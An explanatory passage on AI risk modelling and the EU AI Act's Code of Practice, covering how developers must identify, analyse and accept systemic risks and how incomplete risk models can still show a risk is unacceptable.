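The models are hard to check against reality because the catastrophes they describe have not happened, but researchers can test individual parts. For example, an experiment could compare how many novices complete a hacking task with and without an AI's help. If the AI doubles their success rate but the model uses the same rate for both cases, the model needs correcting.

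### What the EU asks of AI developers

The EU's AI Act has special rules for developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with these rules. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Commission released it on 10 July 2025.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out what developers who sign the Code agree to do about systemic risk. Before putting a model on the market, they must identify its systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether the risks are acceptable. If not, they must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. They must also explain their criteria for an acceptable risk and estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they already have. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of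 probabilities, but it must include the assumptions behind it.

Measure 3.3 of the Code covers risk modelling. *Open Problems* explains that the Code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining the term, and that experts disagree about what qualifies. A developer could therefore argue for a fault tree, a Bayesian network or a combination of methods.

The chapter allows a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out a systemic risk. A tree of known failures could rarely do that for a general-purpose model, because the developer would have to show that no important branch was missing. When there is too little data to assess a risk completely, the chapter invokes the precautionary principle and tells developers to consider where current trends in research and adoption are heading.

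An incomplete model can still show that a risk is unacceptable. If sound estimates for the known routes already exceed the developer's limit, any missing routes would only increase the risk. If the known routes fall below the limit, the developer needs further evidence before accepting the risk.
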